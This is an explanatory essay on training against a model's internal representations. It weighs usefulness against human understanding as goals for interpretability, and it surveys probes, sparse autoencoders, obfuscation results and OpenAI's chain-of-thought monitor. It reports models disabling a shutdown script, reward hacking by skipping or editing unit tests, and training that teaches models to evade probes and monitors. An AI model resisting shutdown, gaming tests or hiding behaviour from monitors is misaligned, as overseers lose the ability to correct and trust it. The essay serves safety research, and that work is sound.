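# Should interpretability serve model improvement or human understanding? The case for and against training on a model's internal representations

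## Two uses of interpretability, and how training can act on a model's internals

Interpretability is the study of what an artificial neural network represents and computes internally. Developers choose the network's design, data and training procedure, and training, rather than a programmer, sets its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. As a result, a network may write working software even though its developers cannot explain how it does so. Interpretability tools provide part of the explanation by identifying which concepts a network encodes, where it encodes them, and how they affect its output.

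Researchers disagree about what interpretability tools are for. Some want to use them in training, so that what a tool finds in a model helps determine how the model changes. Others think the tools are mainly useful for showing people what a model is doing, and warn that training a model against a tool's readings will ruin the tool. Among AI safety researchers, this warning has become a widely held rule against training on interpretability at all.

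### Two standards for a good tool

The two sides disagree about whether an interpretability tool should be judged by how much it improves models or by how truly it describes them to people. Improvement here means making models safer, more accurate or easier to repair. A true description counts as success under the second standard even if nobody changes the model afterwards.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a version of the usefulness standard in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a conversation published by the research organisation FAR.AI. He advised picking something worth getting good at, trying the simplest method first, such as prompting the model, and moving to more complex methods only when simpler ones fail.

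Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) try to combine both standards in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with nearly thirty authors. They define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A person could meet that definition by correctly predicting what the network will do, without changing it, or by making a repair that works.

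The truth standard is hard to apply because a false explanation can be convincing. Sharkey and colleagues cite several "interpretability illusions", persuasive explanations that later proved wrong. Researchers therefore test an explanation by using it to predict how a component will respond to new inputs, or how deleting that component will change the output. In one image network, they replaced the parts that detect curves with handmade substitutes based on their explanation. Usefulness is also some evidence of truth, so a more demanding test is to use the explanation for an engineering task and compare the result with that of the best method that ignores the model's internals.

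An interpretability result can still meet one standard without meeting the other. Researchers found that a small network which performs modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) had learned a method built on Fourier transforms. This account was true and surprising, but it improved no product. Conversely, a developer can subtract a direction from a model's activations and get better answers without knowing what else the direction encodes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* records the engineer's complaint that understanding without an application misses the objective. It also cites Krishnan's sharper objection that, if the aim is fairness or safety, insisting on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space". In some work, though, human understanding is itself the useful result. For example, one group extracted chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero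 and taught them to top grandmasters.

### What the tools read

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the activation at that layer. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with every input, so they are the natural place to look for what the model is representing at a given moment.

An activation is also a point in a space with one axis for each number in the list. A feature is a direction or pattern in that space that corresponds to a concept, such as French text or an attempt to deceive. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Many concepts seem to work this way. Sharkey and colleagues note that some do not, and that the field still has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

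A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept from a model's activations. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, record the activations, and fit a rule to tell them apart. The rule is usually a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the activation and a positive result means that the concept is present. A probe can be frozen, meaning that it stays fixed while the model trains, or retrained, meaning that researchers refit it to the changed model. Probes find only concepts that someone has labeled, and because they detect correlation, they can identify a concept accurately from activations that don't influence the output.

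A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that represents each activation using a few features from a large set and tries to rebuild the activation from them. People or another language model name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. The rebuilt activation loses some information. When researchers substituted the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4's own activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

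### How training changes a model

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's output is. For every weight, an algorithm computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. The gradient travels backwards through the network and through anything else a developer puts between the weights and the loss, such as a probe.

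Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has general abilities, usually on a smaller and more targeted dataset. The data may be example answers to imitate, or pairs of answers with the better one labeled.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set out the known ideal solution to this problem:

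q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Here p(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to a response y, q(y) is the probability after training, r(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty on drift from the starting model. With β = 1, training multiplies the probability of a response, relative to one that scores two points lower, by about 7.4. Because r is a single number, it combines everything that separates high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones, including properties that nobody meant to reward. If the preferred answers in a dataset are also the flattering ones, the model will learn to flatter.

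### Four routes from a reading to the weights

Knowledge of the internals could correct for this, and training can use it at several points. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, lists the loss, the reward and the activations. Bhalla and colleagues add the training data.

The most direct way to train on a model's internals is to add a probe's score to the loss and let the gradient flow through the probe. Training can then use the gradient to adjust each weight in the direction that lowers the score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) used this method. The model wrote responses, a probe scored the activations behind each token (a word or piece of a word) for harmfulness, and the loss included a penalty of max(0, 1 + z) for a score of z. The penalty is zero only when z is −1 or lower, which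 means the probe rates the activations as harmless by a clear margin.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have proposed a variant that penalises the model's reliance on a concept, measured by how much the output changes when the activation moves along the concept's direction (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). A model that screens job applicants can then still encode an applicant's gender without penalty, as long as its verdict does not depend on it.

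A developer can instead use the probe score as a reward in reinforcement learning, as Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) do in *Features as Rewards*, or subtract it from an existing reward. Training then makes higher-reward responses more common, but no gradient passes through the probe. This is similar to ordinary practice because, as a commenter under Nanda's post observed, a conventional reward model with a linear output layer is more or less a probe on a network's final layer.

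Fel and colleagues write the difference between penalty and reward as an equation. In simplified form, let c be the cost that the probe assigns to a response y, p(y) the probability that the model writes y, and E an average over the responses it writes. Then

∇E[c] = E[c · ∇log p(y)] + E[∇c]

The term with log p(y) changes which responses the model tends to write. The ∇c term changes the activations behind a response, so training can lower the score without changing the wording. Using the score as a reward drops the ∇c term, but the activations can still shift as the weights change. Some developers therefore run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, so that the trained model can lower its score only by writing something different.

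A forum post, *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, gives an intuitive argument that rewards based on a probe should do less damage than gradients through it. Suppose a model writes 32 responses to a programming task and an accurate probe flags 16 of them for reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a trick instead of doing the task. Nearly all of the other 16 went unflagged because the model did not cheat, so reinforcing them mostly strengthens honest work. With a gradient through the probe, the model can learn to evade it by rotating one direction in the activations, which takes far less change than removing a complicated behaviour. The argument is strongest at the start of training, because every round also reinforces the few responses that did fool the probe, and their share can grow. One commenter under Nanda's post expected rewards to turn out worse, because evasion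 learned that way might carry over to other probes.

So far the evidence supports the forum post. Fel and colleagues compared the two routes using a harmfulness probe on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured the probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful text above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The original probe's AUROC started at 0.87. It fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates when gradients passed through the probe, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 when the probe was used as a reward. They ran each setting only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

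Developers can also change activations or gradients during training. Steering adds a concept's direction to the activations, and ablation removes it. Bhalla and colleagues explain why a developer might steer toward an unwanted trait. If steering already supplies the flattery in a flattering example, the weights don't have to change to produce it, so the flattery disappears when the developer turns the steering off. A related technique masks the gradients so that chosen data can update only chosen parts of the network.

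The remaining method is to change the training data. A probe or sparse autoencoder scores each example, or each word, for the unwanted concept, and the developer removes those with high scores or gives them less weight. The developer can also add an instruction that explicitly requests the trait, so that the model associates the trait with the instruction. Because the tool is not part of the loss, gradient descent does not directly optimize the model against it. But some traits are not confined to particular parts of the data. When Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in a dataset, filtering out individual words worked less well than the other methods for broad traits such as cheerfulness and formality.

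### A toy example

A probe's reading can diverge from a model's behaviour, as a simple example shows. Suppose an activation is (h1, h2), the strength of an unwanted behaviour is h1 + h2, and a probe reads only h1. The activation starts at (2, 0), so the behaviour has strength 2 and the probe correctly reads 2. The developer then penalises h1.

If the task still needs a total of 2, the loss is

(h1 + h2 − 2)² + h1²

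At (2, 0) the task term is zero and the penalty pushes h1 down. As soon as h1 drops, the total falls below 2, and the task term pushes both numbers up equally. The penalty holds back only h1, so h2 rises. With a step size of 0.1, the activation moves to (1.6, 0), then (1.36, 0.08), then (1.20, 0.19), and settles at (0, 2), the only point where the loss is zero. The behaviour dips to about 1.39 and then recovers completely, but the probe now reads zero. This outcome, in which the behaviour persists but the tool no longer detects it, is called obfuscation. (Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention", to avoid suggesting that the training algorithm intends to hide anything.) A new probe, fitted to the changed model, would find the concept in h2.

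If the task does not need the total, the loss is h1². Nothing acts on h2, so it stays at 0 while h1 shrinks, and training ends at (0, 0) with the behaviour gone. The point (0, 2) would satisfy the penalty equally well, but nothing pushes the activation there. Nanda argues more generally that gradient descent takes the path of least resistance. An intervention has to be very robust if the model can only do the task by breaking it, but much less robust if the task has another good solution.

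A probe may also capture only part of what drives the behaviour. Suppose the two components start at (0.5, 1.5) and task performance again doesn't depend on their total. The penalty removes the 0.5 and leaves the 1.5, so three quarters of the behaviour remains even though the task doesn't require it.

| Case | Start | End | Behaviour at end | Original probe | New probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
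| Task needs a total of 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | finds it in h2 |
| Task indifferent | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | nothing to find |
| Task indifferent, probe reads a part | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | finds it in h2 |

The frozen-probe runs of Libon and colleagues look most like the partial probe. Besides the probe penalty, their loss had only a term that kept the model close to its old behaviour on harmless requests, so it did not reward harmful answers. Even so, the probe penalty fell to zero while harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, an automated scale on which higher means more harmful. When they kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmfulness fell much further. Fresh linear probes still separated harmful from harmless text in the finished models, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. Part of the reduction in harmfulness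 came with a loss of quality, as the models hardly ever refused outright and a large share of their answers to harmful requests was disrupted text.

Whether retraining the probe stays safe under more pressure is an open question. Nanda guesses that retraining makes the training more effective and the model harder to probe. Fel and colleagues made an unwanted concept harder to probe in a small artificial network whose task needed that concept. They located the concept's linear direction, deleted it, let training continue, and repeated. With 20 or more training steps between deletions, the concept kept returning in a form that a linear probe could read. With 10 or fewer, a linear probe found almost nothing, but the network still did its task nearly as well as possible, and a nonlinear probe recovered the concept almost perfectly. The network had come to encode the concept as something like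 a product of two quantities, which a linear probe cannot detect because it computes a weighted sum. This was a single run of a tiny network, and it used ablation where Libon and colleagues used a penalty, so the two results do not contradict each other. The task's need for the concept may well explain the difference.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) applies this principle to probes. As the toy example shows, the failure also requires that training can change the measure without changing what it measures. Ordinary rewards can fail in the same way, and Nanda objects that it is inconsistent to accept this risk for behaviour but forbid it for internals. His critics reply that internals are more useful as a held-out check, a test whose results are never used in training.

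### Four questions for each experiment

Experiments on training with a model's internals differ in so many ways that a report of only success or failure is hard to use. Readers first need to know which tool the researchers used and whether they froze or retrained it. They then need to know how the tool's output affected the weights, since a probe that keeps working when used as a reward can fail when used as a penalty.

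After training against an interpretability tool, any change in the model's behaviour must be measured without that tool, because a reading of zero fits several outcomes. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study of models that cheat on coding tests, classifies the outcomes of training against a deception detector. The model either remains honest or becomes deceptive through one of two kinds of obfuscation.

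The last question is whether the probe still works after training. Fel and colleagues grade the answer in five levels. At the strictest level, the original probe works unchanged. The next three allow a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe, or a probe at another layer of the same network. The loosest level uses a different model to judge the text, so success there is no evidence that anyone can still read the concept inside the trained model.

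## Google DeepMind and Anthropic: judging interpretability by results

For years the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic pursued what researchers call ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and explaining how those parts produce behaviour. In 2025 and 2026 both teams changed course, and they now choose much of their work by whether it will help make AI systems safer in the near future. Two of the field's leading groups have therefore moved a long way towards the usefulness standard, though this does not commit either to training on a model's internals.

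### The engineer's standard

Before either decision, MIT doctoral student Stephen Casper argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help an engineer diagnose and repair a network.

Casper and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea the same year, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small pasted picture or an everyday object. Because the researchers knew every trigger, they could check whether a tool had found it. Sixteen tools that highlight the important parts of an image often failed to pick out the trigger, even when the image contained it. The researchers also tested whether images generated from the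 network by other tools helped people identify the trigger.

A tool could do well on this benchmark only by helping people learn something true about the network, so the benchmark tested both usefulness and accuracy. The main doubt is whether planted faults resemble those that arise naturally in training.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

DeepMind's team later ran this kind of test on its own main tool. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it hoped would turn any activation into a readable list of concepts. Researchers usually score an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds activations with a given number of active features, and the designs kept improving on that measure. But nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the team could not tell whether a better score meant a truer description.

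In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*, published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a practical task on which autoencoders should have an advantage, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected a probe built on a few autoencoder features to avoid this and so work better on unfamiliar kinds of request.

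The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse. The team also made harmless examples that look harmful, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The unfamiliar test set had another 3,850 examples from different datasets. Its jailbreaks and its ways of making harmless requests look harmful did not appear in the training data.

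The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fit it and handled new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

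The team also fitted linear probes to the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations and compared them with probes fitted to the original activations. Using the reconstructions lowered performance by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of request, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set, or 0.039 after the chat training. The autoencoder was therefore discarding information that the probe needed to generalise.

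This is strong evidence about one task but weaker evidence about autoencoders in general, because the ordinary probe scored 0.999 and left the autoencoder almost no room to do better. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should outperform a probe. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and an autoencoder may represent accidental differences in a dataset as cleanly as the real difference.

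The autoencoders did prove useful for checking the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless examples, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before training any of the probes, so the ordinary probes benefited too. The autoencoders' advantage in finding such flaws may be small, however. In a parallel study, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found similar ones by looking at the texts to which an ordinary probe responds most strongly.

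Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, focused on conditions that make probing difficult, such as scarce or mislabeled data. Autoencoders sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a combination of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. The researchers also reviewed earlier successes in using autoencoder features to remove bias from a classifier or stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each of those studies examined a single example in detail, and some compared the autoencoder approach with weak alternatives.

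These results show that autoencoders are less useful than hoped, and a later experiment suggests that they are also less accurate. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Artificial data may be unlike a language model's activations, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction while finding mostly the wrong features. In this case, the practical tests were a better guide than the reconstruction score to whether autoencoders had found the true features.

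### DeepMind's argument for proxy tasks

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as the team's goal, though they agreed that others should keep trying. They now aim to help achieve a good outcome from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that had become important, that of large models acting over many steps in complex environments. And as models grew more capable, it became possible to study by experiment some safety questions that had been hypothetical.

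Nanda and colleagues recommend that each project have a "North Star", a real safety goal, and a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. They test a proxy by asking whether success on it would actually convince them that they were closer to the goal. Reconstruction error fails, because nobody can say what a slightly lower error allows a researcher to do. The team felt that it had learned little about whether autoencoders work from six months of improving such scores, and far more from the practical tasks. (Goodfire makes a related claim, that the results of training can give interpretability a measure to climb.)

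A proxy can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. It would score very well on a carelessly built benchmark but miss real strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could fail to measure progress toward the goal, and to replace the proxy when it does fail.

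They define "task" broadly, so a correct prediction based on an explanation of the model also counts. This brings the pragmatic position close to the truth standard. It rules out explanations that lead to no prediction anyone can check.

One of the team's investigations shows how much researchers can learn by following Nanda's advice to start with the simplest method. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems in a computer terminal and warned that the machine would shut down before the model had finished them. The model could disable the shutdown script and sometimes did, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like an AI system resisting control. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and hypothesized that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to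 state that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

The researchers had explained a worrying behaviour and tested the explanation without examining any activations. However, the result may not generalise far. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda and colleagues had no access to those models' internals, so they could only guess why.

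They consider sparse autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but prefer a purpose-built dataset and a probe when researchers already know what they want to find. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, autoencoders did no better than simple steering.

The most serious criticism in the comments under the post was that nobody can identify the practical payoff of the most important breakthroughs in advance. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around one. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest successes, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they argue that most interpretability researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the next researcher should probably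 choose something else. They explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before asking whether the work has produced anything testable.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. It had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the previous year the team had shifted towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its text, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

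Anthropic's reasons differ from DeepMind's in one important way. DeepMind's team had been pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from the chain of thought, but Lindsey worries that the chain of thought is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The more of a model's reasoning happens only in its activations, the more a developer needs tools that read them. The success of simple methods in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to which methods will work on later models.

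Lindsey also points to incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and which part of its situation led to the action, and the company has to explain the answer to the public. The useful product of this work is an explanation, so although Anthropic judges interpretability by results, many of the results it wants are the kind the truth standard requires.

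### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

A 2026 blog essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that a team cannot pursue both standards for long. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of work, because researchers must collect activations, build tools and check what the tools find. This puts them at a disadvantage if they compete on a safety metric with people who only write prompts. The projects that survive will be those that improved the metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. After a while, colleagues will recognise only an improved metric as progress.

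The essay's main example is a tool in which one language model describes another model's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the tool could describe something the activation does not contain. The author concludes that such a tool does not explain a mechanism and may also be unsafe as a monitor, since it might invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. The author wants researchers to commit either to understanding how the model works or to improving a metric.

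The shutdown investigation fits the first half of this argument, since an easy method won and nobody studied the internals. The autoencoder results fit it less well, because researchers learned from the metric that they had understood less than they thought, so it did not crowd out understanding. A well-designed task would also expose invented descriptions, for instance by checking the descriptions against a model whose hidden goal the testers already know.

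The essay is more persuasive about which projects get started. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to abandon a line of work if an extended trial finds no task it helps with, and it demands stronger justification for studies of very small or artificial models. Under these rules, the work on modular addition in a small network would have been harder to start, even though it could have passed a test of prediction.

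### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he presented as a personal view. He compares behavioural tests of AI models to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time and guessing at what is happening. A debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals several false assumptions at once. If a model's behaviour is consistent with both honest and feigned cooperation, more behavioural tests may not show which it is, but understanding the mechanism could.

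This is an argument about usefulness, and researchers can test it with the methods DeepMind recommends. They could plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether investigators who have a mechanistic explanation find it sooner than those who don't.

Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones, so a safety technique that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao compares relying on such a technique to repairing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. Someone who knows why a technique works can say which changes would break it. This argument is harder to test than the other, because no score on today's models measures that benefit. Nanda and colleagues answer that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models if they arrive soon, and that nobody knows which deeper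 findings would carry over to a very different design. The two sides therefore disagree partly about AI's future, and Gao's position is stronger if dangerous systems take longer to arrive.

A commenter under Gao's post connected this to training, arguing that pragmatic methods often find a signal inside the model and then optimise against it, so the risk of obfuscation limits their use. A deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause of a fault instead, and it might also be harder for training to evade. That would be a strong reason to prefer understanding even for someone who cares only about better models, but the commenter offered no experiment to support the conjecture.

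Gao also argues that progress on ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature activates, replace the feature's real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also delete everything outside a circuit, the set of components that supposedly produces a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

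Progress on weaker versions has been quick. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model chooses the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, and it left out a large part of the network. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, under a somewhat stricter deletion test. These are the clearest explanations so far, but they are of models that nobody uses, which the team trained to have very few connections. The 2022 researchers studied an existing model, and Gao expects that the team's method can be extended to existing models too.

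One commenter doubted that anyone could reach the goal even in principle, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering a single question about the model with certainty is no easier, since it requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. In practice, networks often compensate when a researcher deletes a component, which makes even approximate explanations fragile. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue, because its findings seemed more likely to apply to future systems.

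Past research gives some evidence on how long understanding takes to produce practical results. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts lists analyses that led to better models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image network was responding to and used it to design a classifier that beat the best existing ones. Other researchers discovered induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. This finding led to better state space models, a family of language models without standard attention. A third group noticed that image networks were using unimportant patches of the picture as scratch space, and improved the networks by giving them extra tokens for that purpose.

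In these cases people learned something from a network and then designed a better one, without needing to train on a tool's readings. Some of the improvements came quickly. Anthropic researchers described induction heads in 2021 and 2022, and H3, one of the state space models on Potts's list, appeared at the end of 2022, within the 18 months that Lindsey now allows. But those researchers were not trying to improve state space models and could hardly have named this use in a research plan. The examples show that understanding sometimes leads to improvement, but not how often, because Potts does not count the analyses that led nowhere.

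### Whether networks are already readable

Both sides of this dispute had assumed that complete understanding would be extremely difficult, but the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata challenged this in October 2026. The difficulty begins with neurons, the individual units in each layer of a network. Many neurons seemed to serve several unrelated functions. A famous one in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to separate these concepts.

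Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence, including evidence Cammarata helped produce. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and they interpreted this as superposition. Cammarata now points out that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons, so the network was not storing the car feature there.

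The image network in that study, InceptionV1, had almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and data the same, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally interpretable. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things together.

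Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, have one main function. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mess to neurons that start responding to related patterns during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains the original letters.

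The 90 percent figure is rough. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the number changes with how many weak activations one counts and how broadly one defines a single job. But independent work supports the general claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron responded to two apparently unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and added the name "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

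If this is right, the failures of sparse autoencoders count against that one tool but not against the goal of understanding networks. According to Africa's summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata found that the autoencoders mostly recovered copies of neurons the network already had.

The strongest objections concern the gap between reading a model's parts and understanding the whole model. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that few neurons matter at a time. In one model, they kept only the most active 7.8 percent of the neurons they studied for each token, and the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit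 fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token. Even if every neuron has a clear label, the explanation of a single token gets longer as models grow.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but thinks that something like superposition does occur in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Many probes read the residual stream, including those in DeepMind's study of harmful intent. Even if neurons were readable, a developer could not learn from them alone what else such a probe is picking up.

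Neurons have now been compared with other methods on practical tasks, as autoencoders were, with similar results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training a detector. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

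Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models scored lower on a test of that knowledge, but for most of the training methods the knowledge still seemed to be present in the network. The neurons helped to show how the training had hidden it.

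## OpenAI's chain-of-thought experiment and the rule against training on interpretability

The case against training on interpretability goes back at least to June 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky included it in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

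Suppose, for example, that a model cheats on 200 of 1,000 tasks, and a monitor catches 95 percent of the cheating and never flags honest work. If the developer rewards only unflagged attempts, training reinforces 800 honest attempts and 10 cheats. Cheats make up only 1.2 percent of the rewarded attempts, compared with 20 percent of all attempts, which is an improvement. But training also strengthens whatever made those 10 cheats hard to catch. If cheating earns the reward more reliably than honest work does, such cheats will become more common with every round, and eventually an unflagged attempt may no longer be almost certainly honest.

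The argument against training on interpretability is strongest when developers have no other way to tell whether the model has improved or the detector has stopped working. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable system to choose its visible behaviour to deceive people. If so, testing its outputs would not show which had happened. A developer who trains on the detector gains one training signal among many, but could lose the only evidence about whether the model can be trusted.

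Yudkowsky did not think leaving the detector alone would be enough. In the preceding entry on the list, he points out that knowing a system is planning harm does not tell anyone how to build one that isn't.

### What OpenAI measured

In March 2025 OpenAI tested the argument on a model's chain of thought. It announced the results in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, and Baker, Huizinga and colleagues give the full account in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

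The researchers first asked whether a monitor could catch cheating. OpenAI was training a reasoning model, more capable than its o3-mini, on coding tasks. For each task, the model had to add a feature to a software project and make all the unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) pass. The model found two shortcuts that worked on nearly every task. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or trigger an error that made the test software skip them.

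The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model prompted to look for this kind of cheating. A simple text search could find both shortcuts afterwards, so the researchers could calculate the monitor's recall, the share of actual cheating that it flagged.

| Monitor | What it read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
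| GPT-4o | Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Actions, outputs and reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% |

GPT-4o was a much better monitor when it could read the reasoning. In this run, the researchers used its flags to find and fix faulty tasks, and did not include its judgments in the reward.

The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward in a separate experiment with a less advanced model. The tasks were similar, but here the model could edit the tests, though this was against its instructions. An attempt counted as cheating if the final code passed all the tests as the model left them but failed at least one of the original tests. This measure did not depend on the monitor, which now read only the chain of thought.

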